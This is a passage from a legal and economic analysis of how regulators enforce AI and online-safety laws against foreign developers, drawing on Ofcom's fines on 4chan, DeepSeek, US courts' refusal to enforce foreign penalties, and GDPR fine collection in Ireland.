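Let F be the fine, A the assets that the regulator can seize, and V the value to the company of staying in the market, which is mostly the profit it expects to make there. A company that refuses to pay loses A when the authorities seize its property, and loses V if they shut it out. It will therefore pay if F is smaller than A + V, and otherwise it will do better to let them take what they can. This gives

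effective penalty = min(F, A + V)

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The three developers below are invented.

| | Large foreign developer | Local start-up | Open-weight developer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €20 billion | €1 million | €400 million |
| Maximum fine (F) | €600 million | €15 million | €15 million |
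| Assets within reach (A) | €300 million | €2 million | €0 |
| Value of staying in the EU market (V) | €5 billion | €1 million | €0 |
| Effective penalty | €600 million | €3 million | €0 |

The large developer makes €1 billion a year in the EU, and V is five years of that profit, or €5 billion. Its European property would cover only half the fine, but it pays in full because refusing would put the €5 billion at risk. The start-up can't pay €15 million and would go bankrupt. The Commission could then collect at most the start-up's €2 million in assets, and the owners would also lose the €1 million they expected to earn. The open-weight developer would lose perhaps some reputation, but nothing else.

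The Commission can thus impose a loss 200 times as large on the foreign company as on the local one. The start-up's loss is far larger relative to its size, because €3 million is three years of its turnover while €600 million is about 11 days of the large developer's. An official who doesn't want to bankrupt a local company over missing documents has another reason to spend the year on the foreign one.

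The AI Act's lower cap for small companies apparently doesn't apply to the Commission's fines on model providers. The cap is in Article 99, which, as adopted in 2024, covers fines by national authorities, for example over high-risk systems, and limits small and medium-sized companies to the lower of the two amounts. For the start-up in the table, that would be 3% of €1 million, or €30,000. Article 101, which covers the Commission's fines, contains no such rule, but it does require fines to be proportionate, so the Commission would be unlikely to fine the start-up anywhere near €15 million.

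Real companies behave much as the first column suggests. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of $403 billion last year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026), so its maximum fine under the AI Act would be about $12 billion. Google recently lost its appeal against a $4.5 billion EU antitrust fine and received another fine of $1 billion in July 2026, yet it has not left Europe, presumably because the market is worth more to it than these fines. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to share its Mythos model with the EU, after months of requests but before the Commission could compel it.

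Exclusion from the market is a much bigger threat than a fine. The large developer in the table would lose €5 billion, more than eight times the maximum fine. But European companies that had built products on its model would be harmed too, and very few European developers could offer a replacement. The Commission could plausibly shut out one American developer, because customers could switch to another, but it could hardly shut out all of them at once.

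If a company doubts that the regulator would exclude it, V adds less to the effective penalty. If q is the chance that refusing to pay leads to exclusion, the effective penalty becomes min(F, A + q × V). A remote seller with no European assets and €30 million at stake there would pay a €15 million fine if exclusion were certain. At a 10% chance of exclusion, it would pay at most €3 million, the same as the local start-up's effective penalty.

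The formula also leaves out enforcement against individuals. Police and courts can reach a start-up's directors if they live in the country, but usually not executives in San Francisco. This narrows the gap between the first two columns but doesn't change what the Commission can collect.

### The charge of protectionism

A local company's employees and owners can vote, so a minister whose regulator ruins the company may lose votes at the next election. A fine on a Californian company is unlikely to lose any politician a seat and may send customers to local competitors.

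A small bias of this kind can change which case a regulator takes. In the earlier worked example, a regulator that cared only about harm preferred the local case, which prevented 0.16 units of harm per staff-month, to the case against an absent foreign developer, which prevented 0.125. Suppose the regulator now subtracts the damage a sanction does to the local company but ignores the damage to the foreign one. If it puts the local damage at more than 0.22 units, the local case is worth less than 0.8 × 0.78 / 5, or about 0.125, per staff-month, and the regulator takes the foreign case.

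The US government believes that European regulators are doing something like this on a large scale. In a February 2025 memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*, President Trump promised tariffs and other measures against foreign fines, taxes and rules that are discriminatory or disproportionate, or that are meant to move money or intellectual property from American companies to foreign governments and the businesses they favour. After the Google fine in July 2026, he wrote that the United States "is not a 'PIGGYBANK' for Europe" and accused the EU of robbing American companies and, through them, American taxpayers.

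ITIF (2026) makes the most detailed case. It counts more than 100 policies in dozens of countries that it says target a few American firms, often while exempting domestic and Chinese competitors. The list includes digital services taxes, rules on storing data locally, content quotas and "exorbitant fines". Most of these are laws, not enforcement decisions. A tax that only large platforms pay may be protectionist, but it is not an enforcement asymmetry. Only the fines, and the competition cases behind some of them, are direct evidence of whether foreign companies face more enforcement.

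ITIF's complaint that South Korea's AI Basic Act singles out foreign firms has a similar weakness. In the draft rules of September 2025, a foreign company had to appoint a domestic agent if it met any one of four conditions:

- annual revenue above 1 trillion won (about $690 million);
- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won (about $6.9 million);
- more than a million Korean users a day, averaged over three months;
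- an order to take corrective action after a serious safety incident.

Only three breaches of Korea's AI law carry an administrative fine. Two of them, failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI and disobeying a corrective order, apply to everyone. The third, failing to appoint a local agent, applies only to foreign companies. Appointing an agent puts a foreign company in roughly the same position as a Korean one, which already has an address in the country and directors whom the ministry can call. This weakens ITIF's argument that stricter rules for foreign firms alone create loopholes for domestic ones. The maximum fine, about $20,000, is far too small to protect Korean developers from competition with Google.

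Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, gives better evidence of protectionism, though from telecommunications. Korea's rules on who pays for internet traffic favour domestic carriers and internet companies over foreign ones such as Meta and Netflix. Global providers responded by moving many servers to neighbouring countries, and some analysts concluded that this made service slower and less reliable for Korean users. Mok thinks Korea's legislature generally leans towards protectionist laws. If so, that is a reason to watch how the ministry chooses its AI cases once it starts imposing fines.

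### Size or nationality

The usual reply to complaints of discrimination is that regulators pursue the largest companies, which happen to be foreign. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article lists six "gatekeepers", companies large enough to fall under the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Markets Act: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Five of the six are American, which Americans can cite as evidence of discrimination. But no European company runs a search engine or smartphone system anywhere near the size of Google's, and ByteDance's inclusion counts against the idea that the EU spares Chinese rivals.

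Bradford answers the protectionism charge by pointing out that European companies were rarely the main winners from the EU's antitrust cases against technology companies. Most of the winners were other American companies, including some whose complaints had started the cases. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, also blamed the 2026 fine on what he called self-serving complainants, but such complainants need not be European.

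This reply seems even stronger for frontier AI. If the Commission restricted access to one of OpenAI's models, most European customers would probably move to Anthropic or Google, and only some to Mistral. A government can help its own developers this way only if they can take over the business. The EU has very few such developers, while South Korea has several, so the protectionist motive should be stronger in Seoul than in Brussels.

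A legislature that wants to burden foreign companies can still set a size threshold just above its largest local company and call the rule neutral. Europe has too few large frontier AI developers to separate the effects of size and nationality, but merger control offers many pairs of similar foreign and local companies, which economists have used to test for protectionism. The largest GDPR fines have also gone mainly to foreign companies, but that alone doesn't show whether size or nationality was the reason.

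### How retaliation can protect foreign developers

If regulators do enforce more strictly against foreign companies, the companies' home states can retaliate. The main US tool for this is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs and other sanctions against countries whose trade practices the US finds unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened a Section 301 investigation of Brazil that covers its digital trade practices (USTR, *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation, Hearing, and Request for Public Comments*, 2025).

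US retaliation can target industries other than the one in dispute. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including the software company SAP, the delivery company DHL and Mistral AI, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Mistral is the EU's leading frontier developer. It could lose some of its American customers because of a European decision against an American company, so it has a reason to hope that Brussels is lenient with its American rivals.

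The threats became broader in 2026. In June, the day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country that taxes the digital services of American companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). In July, 25 members of the House of Representatives asked for a Section 301 investigation of the EU's digital laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The Google fine followed two days later, and the Trade Representative said it created uncertainty for the trade deal (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*). Trump announced an investigation the next day.

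The investigation had been announced but not opened. The Trade Representative still had to publish a notice, define the scope and invite comments (TrendForce, 2026), and as of 27 July the public record contained little beyond the announcement and official criticism. In November Washington proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU and South Korea, but gave excess industrial capacity as the reason (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). None of these disputes began with a fine under an AI safety law.

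Threats like these give regulators a reason to avoid foreign cases, which supports the opposite view that they prefer local targets. In the earlier example, the 40-month case against a foreign developer with offices and customers in the country was expected to prevent 25 units of harm. If the regulator also counts damage from retaliation, the foreign case remains the better choice until that damage exceeds 18.6 units, about three-quarters of the harm prevented. Retaliation would have to be very damaging to change the choice, but a tariff on cars or medicines could easily be.

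The EU has not obviously given in. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, two months after the memorandum, and Google a year later. In June 2026, ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) still recommended an investigation if talks failed. By late July, ITIF (2026) was complaining that the EU had not changed its approach or got the message. At the end of November, European leaders were open to another fight with Trump over a digital tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which cites Politico.

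However, nobody outside the Commission can say how many cases it decided not to open or how large the fines would have been without the threats. Smaller economies have yielded openly. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. South Korea was still negotiating over American tariffs when its AI law took effect, and Mok expected Washington to react badly to the law.

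The threat of retaliation protects developers according to the power of their home state, whatever assets they have within a regulator's reach. Fining an American developer with a Dublin headquarters and a large European business may be easy but risky, while fining a Canadian developer with the same business would be just as easy and much safer. In 2012, Bradford thought that other states could do little to constrain the EU's regulatory power, and the fines since 2025 mostly support this view. But enforcement of the AI Act is more exposed to trade pressure than enforcement of the GDPR. Independent national authorities that do not negotiate tariffs enforce the GDPR, whereas the Commission both supervises general-purpose models and conducts the EU's trade talks with Washington.

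## What a regulator can do to a developer with no local presence

A regulator can investigate a developer with no office, staff or assets in its jurisdiction, find a breach and announce a fine. It usually can't collect the money, because courts abroad don't enforce other countries' fines, so the developer hardly needs trade threats to protect it. The regulator then has to put pressure on local people and companies whose cooperation the developer needs, such as an app store or an internet provider.

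### Ofcom's fines on 4chan

The best recent example comes from online safety law. Britain's Online Safety Act requires websites and apps to protect British users, especially children, from illegal and harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises more than 100,000 companies, many of them entirely outside the UK. They include 4chan, an American message board that says it has no presence or operations outside the United States.

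In 2025, Ofcom began by asking 4chan for its assessment of the risk from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue. 4chan provided neither. British officials could not investigate in the United States without the US government's consent. *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024) explains that the company's consent is not enough. Kastlová wrote the report for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, but most of its reasoning applies to any regulator.

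Foreign authorities can help a regulator, but they rarely have to. The US Federal Trade Commission has agreements with the Dutch and Irish privacy regulators, but they are voluntary and cover only conduct that is unlawful in both countries. The legal assistance treaty between the EU and the United States binds both sides, but a regulator can use it only if its case is heading for a criminal prosecution. Help is even harder to get from China, because its Data Security Law forbids anyone in the country to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval.

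The regulator must also notify the company. According to the law firm Katten, Ofcom sent its notices by email, and 4chan argued that they had no legal effect in the United States because Ofcom had bypassed the US-UK mutual legal assistance treaty. The argument has some force, since an American court may refuse to recognise a judgment if the defendant had no notice of the proceedings, but 4chan plainly knew about them. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reported that 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster when Ofcom later sent payment details.

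A company can also stay away from the hearing. This is risky in a claim for damages, because a court abroad may enforce the judgment against a defendant who had a fair chance to contest it. Appearing is also risky, because a company that takes part without objecting to the regulator's jurisdiction may lose the right to object later. If the only likely outcome is a fine that no foreign court will collect, a company with nothing in the country has little reason to appear.

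Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering its requests, and daily penalties added £6,000. In March 2026 it fined the site another £520,000, mostly for having no age checks (Ofcom, *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*, 2026). Ofcom gave the site until 2 April to comply or face further penalties totalling £800 a day.

Once a fine is overdue, Ofcom can ask a British court to confirm that the company owes the money as a debt, and bailiffs can then seize the company's British property. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) describes this as relatively straightforward for the biggest technology companies, which usually have assets in the UK. If a company has no UK assets, Ofcom has to find people or property abroad, often with the help of private specialists. Some companies have made this harder by incorporating where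 the public register shows little about them.

Ofcom's last step would be to ask an American court to enforce its penalties. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued in one to stop Ofcom from applying the Act to them. In September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed their suit because Ofcom, as part of a foreign government, was immune. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) quotes him as writing that they were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". They could still raise their objections as a defence if Ofcom sued to collect. The judge added that American courts generally refuse foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution and need not enforce foreign penalties.

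Those remarks were not part of the decision, and the judge left open whether Ofcom's fines are enforceable. In October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of Parliament that if foreign courts obstructed it, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, called this an admission of defeat. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer and campaigns for the GRANITE Act, a bill before both houses of Congress that would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom. If it passes, a regulator that pursues an American website could be sued.

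Other companies have also been slow to pay. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in October that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the amount imposed. Of the nine that hadn't paid, four had blocked British users and three had changed nothing, according to a political blog's account of Dawes's evidence, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026).

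These numbers are evidence against the theory that regulators choose the firms they can reach. Griffiths wrote that much of Ofcom's early enforcement had gone to smaller services that pose particular risks to British users, the vast majority of them overseas. In the expected sanction, p × L, Ofcom made p high for overseas offenders even though L was often close to zero. One reason may be that a case against a company that doesn't defend itself takes little work, and the regulator can announce the fine even if nobody pays it.

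Unpaid fines also make Ofcom look weaker than it is. When a site blocks British visitors, it no longer exposes them to its content, which achieves most of the Act's purpose. In September, a pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000. Byrne writes that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all of them his clients, refused. He has an interest in making Ofcom's reach look alarming, and "not refusing" may only mean that a platform answered a letter. But if he is roughly right, most foreign companies would rather deal with a regulator than test whether it can collect a fine.

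### Why courts do not collect other countries' fines

American courts start from a strong presumption in favour of recognising foreign judgments in private disputes. If someone wins damages in Germany from a Californian company, a Californian court can recognise the judgment, giving it the same force as an American one. The court must refuse if the foreign court was not impartial or had no jurisdiction over the defendant, and it may refuse for other reasons, such as fraud. If a German regulator fined the same company for the same breach, the Californian court would almost certainly refuse to enforce the fine.

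The United States has no general federal law on recognizing foreign judgments and no treaty in force, so each state decides. Most have adopted a model law, the Uniform Foreign Money-Judgments Recognition Act. When Kastlová wrote, 29 states, including California, Delaware and New York, had the 2005 version, and nine more had only the 1962 original. Both versions cover final judgments for a sum of money and exclude judgments for taxes, fines and other penalties. The remaining states reach the same result through case law.

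The *Restatement of the Foreign Relations Law*, a summary of the case law that American judges often follow, stated in 1987 that American courts were "not required" to enforce foreign fines. Since 2018 it has stated that they do not enforce them unless a statute or international agreement authorises it. The usual justification is that a court should not advance another government's interests or have to decide whether that government's public policy is good.

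Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a judgment is a penalty if its purpose is to punish an offence against the public rather than to give a remedy to an injured person. Whether the foreign law is labelled civil or criminal does not matter, nor does whether the money goes to a government. Fines under the EU's AI Act are meant to punish and deter, so they would almost certainly be penalties under this test.

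Kastlová looked for cases in which an American court had enforced a foreign authority's decision, and found a few that come close.

In *Alberta Securities Commission v. Ryckman* (2001), an Arizona court enforced a Canadian judgment for nearly $500,000, which a financial regulator had ordered Ryckman to pay towards the cost of investigating him. The regulator had found that he committed securities fraud but had not fined him. Ryckman had been given hearings and a right of appeal. This suggests that a regulator might recover its costs, but not a fine, from an American company.

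In *Regierungspraesident Land Nordrhein Westfalen v. Rosenthal* (1962), a New York court enforced a German order requiring a former German national to repay a money award that the German authorities had revoked. He had not challenged the order in a German court, but the judges thought the chance to do so was protection enough. They saw the claim as a request for repayment, so the same reasoning would not help a regulator collect a fine, however fair the procedure.

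*Yahoo! v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006) is the closest case to a regulator's dispute with a technology company. French anti-racism groups sued Yahoo because people in France could buy Nazi memorabilia through its auction site. A French court ordered Yahoo to restrict access and threatened a penalty for each day of delay. Yahoo asked the federal courts in California to declare the orders unenforceable. The appeals court dismissed the suit, partly as premature, because the French court had never imposed a penalty. But the judges also thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that any American court would enforce one, noting that the money would go to the French government and not to the groups that had sued.

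The judges in the Yahoo and 4chan cases, twenty years apart, both declined to give the company the ruling it wanted but indicated that it had little to fear. Neither case was an attempt to collect a regulator's fine. Kastlová knew of no American decision enforcing a foreign penalty, and regulators have little reason to spend money on a test case they would probably lose.

The one remaining route is comity, the respect that courts show to the official acts of other countries. The model law has a saving clause that lets judges recognise judgments outside its scope on this ground, and they regularly do so for judgments that don't involve money. In *Petition of Breau* (1989), New Hampshire's highest court accepted a Canadian board's findings against a teacher whose licence it had revoked. Comity is more plausible when the conduct is also unlawful in the home state. Because California has its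 own frontier AI law, its courts might be more willing to recognise a European finding that a developer had concealed a serious incident than a finding that it had no European representative, though the fine would still be a penalty. According to Kastlová, the American "act of state" doctrine only stops American judges from questioning what a foreign government does on its own territory, so an earlier study for the European Data Protection Board was misleading in suggesting that the doctrine might help.

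Regulators would do no better in most other countries. English courts will not enforce the penal, tax or "other public law" of a foreign state, a broader exclusion than the American rule. The 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments excludes administrative matters, as Katten notes. Chinese courts recognise foreign judgments only under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, and refuse any they consider harmful to China's sovereignty, security or public interest.

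The rule protects Europeans as well. Weingarden, in *Privacy across borders*, imagines a woman in France whose website breaks Californian privacy law. California wins a $6 billion penalty against her, and a French court won't enforce it. If Mistral had no assets in the United States, a penalty under California's AI law would meet the same obstacle. This is unlikely to change without a treaty.

### Authorised representatives

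The AI Act requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative, which checks that the provider has written its technical documentation, keeps the documents available for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the authorities why, as Friedl explains for the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Commission therefore learns of the suspected breach but loses its local contact when it needs one.

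A representative would be more useful to a regulator if it were liable for the company's fines. In their first draft guidelines on GDPR representatives, European privacy regulators wrote that authorities could take enforcement action "against" a representative. Few firms then offered the service, according to the law firm Adams and Reese. The final text refers to enforcement "through" the representative, which makes the representative more a channel for communication than a guarantor. The English High Court took a similar view in *Sanso Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), when it threw out a claim against the British representative of an American company for that company's breaches.

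The representative of a frontier developer seems to face no fine of its own under the AI Act. Friedl reads the Act as exposing representatives to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but the provision he cites covers only representatives for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The separate article on general-purpose models allows the Commission to fine only the models' providers.

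Locatefamily.com, a website that publishes people's addresses, ignored the equivalent duty under the GDPR to appoint a representative in the EU. The Dutch privacy regulator fined it €525,000 and then had to ask how it could collect the money. Kastlová, whose report uses the case as its main example, concluded that an American court would refuse to enforce the fine.

### App stores, hosts and internet providers

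A developer with no local presence still needs other companies to reach customers, and a regulator can act against many of those companies. Three countries have tried this, or something close to it, with DeepSeek's chatbot.

Italy was the first country to act against DeepSeek. In January 2025 its privacy regulator asked the company what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after its request, the regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, although people who had installed it could often keep using it.

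South Korea's privacy regulator got further with DeepSeek by making more limited requests. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea on the regulator's recommendation, admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law, and appointed a local agent. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to a company in China without their consent. DeepSeek accepted the regulator's recommendations, and the app returned to Korean stores in late April.

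After DeepSeek ignored the Berlin regulator, German officials used Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act to notify Apple and Google that the app was illegal. The notice was not an order, so Apple and Google could disagree and keep the app. But doing so would put them at risk, because a platform that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability.

Of the three countries' privacy regulators, DeepSeek cooperated only with South Korea's, probably because its demands were easier to meet. The Korean regulator wanted better consent and clearer notices, while the Berlin regulator objected to sending Germans' data to China at all, which DeepSeek could hardly resolve without rebuilding its service. Local assets and market size don't explain the difference, since DeepSeek had no branch in any of the three countries and Germany is a larger market than South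 Korea. DeepSeek also cooperated with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case around the start of 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up.

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with a site, or internet providers to block it in the UK. It must show that the site is still breaking its duties, and an unpaid fine does not count as a breach. A company that has withdrawn from the UK can therefore leave a fine unpaid and still have the option of returning. Ofcom has suggested that Parliament close this gap, and since 2025 it has kept a watchlist of sites that restrict British access (Ofcom 2025). 4chan is still open to British visitors and could be blocked, but Byrne writes that the company has already accepted that possibility. British users could get round a block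 with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

### Local users and foreign directors

A regulator can also act against the people and companies that use a distant developer's product. In 2021, Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police for using Clearview AI's face-search software. The AI Act allows similar cases because it places duties on companies that use high-risk systems at work. These cases are easy to win, and they reduce the developer's sales.

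But the sanction falls on a local organisation for using a product that someone else designed. If regulators often did this, they would create the asymmetry that domestic companies complain about, because they would fine local organisations and not foreign developers. The sanction also would not reach hobbyists who use the product at home.

Directors are harder to reach, but they may be arrested when they travel. According to Katten, the Online Safety Act contains criminal offences that can apply to individuals overseas, who may risk arrest if they visit Britain. In August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the Dubai-based messaging service Telegram, as he arrived at an airport near Paris. Prosecutors accused Telegram of failing to cooperate in fighting crime on its platform.

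A person can be prosecuted only if the law creates an offence, and extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. The AI Act's sanctions for general-purpose models are fines on companies, and directors face no penalty. An executive in San Francisco or Hangzhou can therefore ignore a Commission decision about a model and still travel to the EU without being arrested for it.

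### Exclusion from the market

A ban can work against a developer with no assets in the jurisdiction if the developer wants customers there. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI had a representative in Europe but no European establishment. It cut off Italian users and restored the service about four weeks later, after giving people more information and more control over their data.

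Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This threatens the value of staying in the market (V in the formula for the effective penalty) and doesn't require a foreign court. Losing market access is no threat to a company like 4chan, which makes little from British users, or to a developer that has already left. Exclusion therefore works best against the remote sellers that were most likely to cooperate anyway.

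### Open-weight models

Removing DeepSeek's app from a store does not affect the weights DeepSeek has published. The Italian order concerned the company's own chatbot, so anyone in Italy could still download the model or use a copy run by an American hosting firm that sends no data to China. This may even be a good outcome for a privacy regulator, since the objection was to what the company did with people's data. But it is a bad outcome for a safety regulator, because a model that can help someone build a cyberattack is just as capable on a private computer.

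The most useful target is the repository that stores the weights. Hugging Face, the largest, is an American company with an office in Paris, so European regulators can reach it. They could ask it to delete a model, and most casual users would probably not look further. But people who had already downloaded the weights would keep them, and could upload them elsewhere under another name. Ofcom has the same problem with copies of banned websites, and has suggested "dynamic" court orders that would extend to each new copy without another hearing, though these would not reach copies that people already hold.

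The AI Act also exempts providers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence from appointing a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. The open-weight developers that are hardest to reach may therefore lawfully have no one in the EU to respond to regulators.

### When the duty passes to a local company

If a regulator can't reach a developer, the law can sometimes give the developer's duties to someone the regulator can reach. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set out when this happens for general-purpose models. For example, if a model's licence excludes the EU, as Tencent's does, a company that sells a product built on the model in the EU can become the model's provider.

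A company can also become a provider by retraining a model, if this significantly changes the model's abilities or risks. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the retraining used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

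| What a company in the EU does with a foreign model | Who owes the provider's duties |
|---|---|
| Builds it into a product, after the developer offered it in the EU | The developer |
| Builds it into a product, after the developer clearly excluded the EU | The company in the EU |
| Retrains it with up to a third of the original computing power | Usually the developer |
| Retrains it with more than a third | The company, for its changes; the developer, for the original |

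Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5. A Berlin company adapting the model for legal work would therefore become a provider only if its own training used more than about 1.9 × 10^24. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, and the Commission expected few modifications to qualify. If Moonshot's figure were unknown, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^22, nearly 60 times lower. A developer that publishes nothing about its training can thus make its European customers more likely to take on a provider's duties.

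In most cases, the duties stay with the foreign developer. Moonshot publishes its weights for everyone and Europeans build products on them, but Moonshot alone is responsible for the model, even if the Commission can't make it comply. The duties move to Europe mainly when a developer's licence excludes the EU. Developers that care about European law can therefore pass on duties that others keep but can ignore.

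Article 25 of the Act sets a simpler rule for high-risk systems. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on such a system, changes it substantially or adapts another AI system for a high-risk purpose. A recruitment firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would take on the provider's duties for that tool. The chatbot's original provider must normally help by supplying information, unless it has ruled out such uses. The recruitment firm is still responsible if the original provider is in Hangzhou and doesn't answer.

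Passing a foreign developer's duties to a new provider gives the regulator someone to fine, but that provider may be unable to fulfil them. It can test how the model behaves and document its own changes, but it can't describe training data it never saw or repeat safety tests that needed the original developer's computers. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 and add as much as 17% to development costs. They expect companies to look for lawful ways to avoid the roles that carry the most duties, contrary to the Act's purpose. A small European firm that has inherited a foreign developer's duties might find it cheapest to stop using the model, and a regulator that cares mainly about safety might be content with that.

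## What data protection fines in Europe show

Ofcom's fines on 4chan involve only one company, and a claim about enforcement asymmetry needs many cases under one law. AI safety laws are too new to have produced them. The best substitute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied to foreign companies since May 2018. It covers companies with no office in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Fines for serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

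Regulators issue most of their fines to small local organisations, but foreign technology groups owe most of the money. So far, those groups have paid very little of it.

### Small local fines and huge foreign ones

The law firm CMS keeps a public database of GDPR fines, which by 1 March 2026 held 2,685 with a known amount, date and recipient (*GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026*, 2026). Spain had published more fines than any other country for the seventh year in a row, followed by Italy, Romania and Poland. Many fines are small ones on private individuals and associations, an area where the Spanish regulator is especially active. The usual reason is unlawful video surveillance, which is also the most common reason for fines on hotels, restaurants and bars.

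An understaffed regulator would probably choose cases like these, because a neighbour or customer complains, an inspector can see the camera, and its owner lives in the country. CMS found that complaints remain one of the main drivers of enforcement.

Foreign groups account for most of the value. The fines in the database total about €6.11 billion. The Irish regulator imposed nine of the ten largest, worth €3.92 billion or 64% of the total, on the European arms of Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn. The other 2,676 fines average about €820,000, and most are probably much smaller, because a few dozen large ones raise the average.

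Ireland's share comes from the one-stop shop rule. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main European establishment, which becomes the "lead authority" for its cases. Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn chose Ireland, so a German complaint about Instagram goes to the Irish regulator. Regulators elsewhere have still fined some foreign groups heavily. The Dutch authority imposed a €290 million fine over transfers of drivers' data to the United States, and the French authority fined the Irish company behind the online shop Shein €150 million for tracking visitors without valid consent.

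Average fines can be very misleading about whom a regulator pursues. In 2025 Ireland, the country with the largest fines on foreign companies, issued four fines averaging about €133 million, while German authorities issued 499 averaging about €96,000. But three of the four Irish fines went to local bodies (a university, a training board and the welfare ministry) and together came to €773,000. The fourth was €530 million for TikTok.

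### What Ireland has collected

CMS sorts the fines it lists by business sector and by the regulator's country, but not by who owns the company. Sorting by place of incorporation would count Meta Platforms Ireland, which the Irish regulator fined, as a local company. Fines on local and foreign groups therefore have to be separated by hand, and the Irish list is short enough to do this. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, last updated in April 2026, gives the amount and status of 35 fines totalling €4.04 billion, of which about €20 million has been collected.

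| Recipient | Fines | Total imposed | Fines collected | Money collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish organisations | 22 | €3.3 million | 19 | €2.6 million (79%) |
| Irish subsidiaries of foreign groups | 13 | €4.03 billion | 2 | €17.45 million (0.4%) |

Under Irish law, nobody owes a data protection fine until a court confirms it. If the recipient does not appeal, the regulator must ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine and can then demand payment within 28 days. If the recipient appeals, the regulator cannot collect until the appeal ends. All 11 unpaid fines on foreign groups are under appeal, so the fact that they are unpaid does not by itself show that foreign companies escape fines while Irish ones pay.

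The two foreign companies that no longer had an appeal pending, Meta (€17 million) and Twitter (€450,000), paid their fines in full. Those payments make up 87% of all the money Ireland has collected. The regulator said in January 2026 that it considered none of its fines "uncollectable", according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*. The article makes collection look worse than it is by reporting that less than a tenth of the fines from 2020 had been paid, when the regulator marks all six as collected. The newspaper's figures seem to show the money received in each year, regardless of when the fine was imposed.

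Whether a company appeals depends largely on the size of the fine. Few organisations would go to court over the €40,000 that Maynooth University paid, but Meta has a strong reason to contest a fine of €1.2 billion. The large groups also litigate at several levels at once. The European Data Protection Board's annual report, *Clarity in action*, lists 15 cases before the EU's courts to which the board was a party in 2025. Meta's companies had brought nine of them, the Irish regulator three and TikTok one. The Irish Times reported that many of the unpaid Irish fines depended on one of WhatsApp's cases.

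Delay lowers the loss that a fine causes, even if the company pays in the end. If a is the chance that a court annuls the fine, r the company's yearly cost of capital and t the number of years until it pays, the expected loss in today's money is

L = (1 − a) × F / (1 + r)^t

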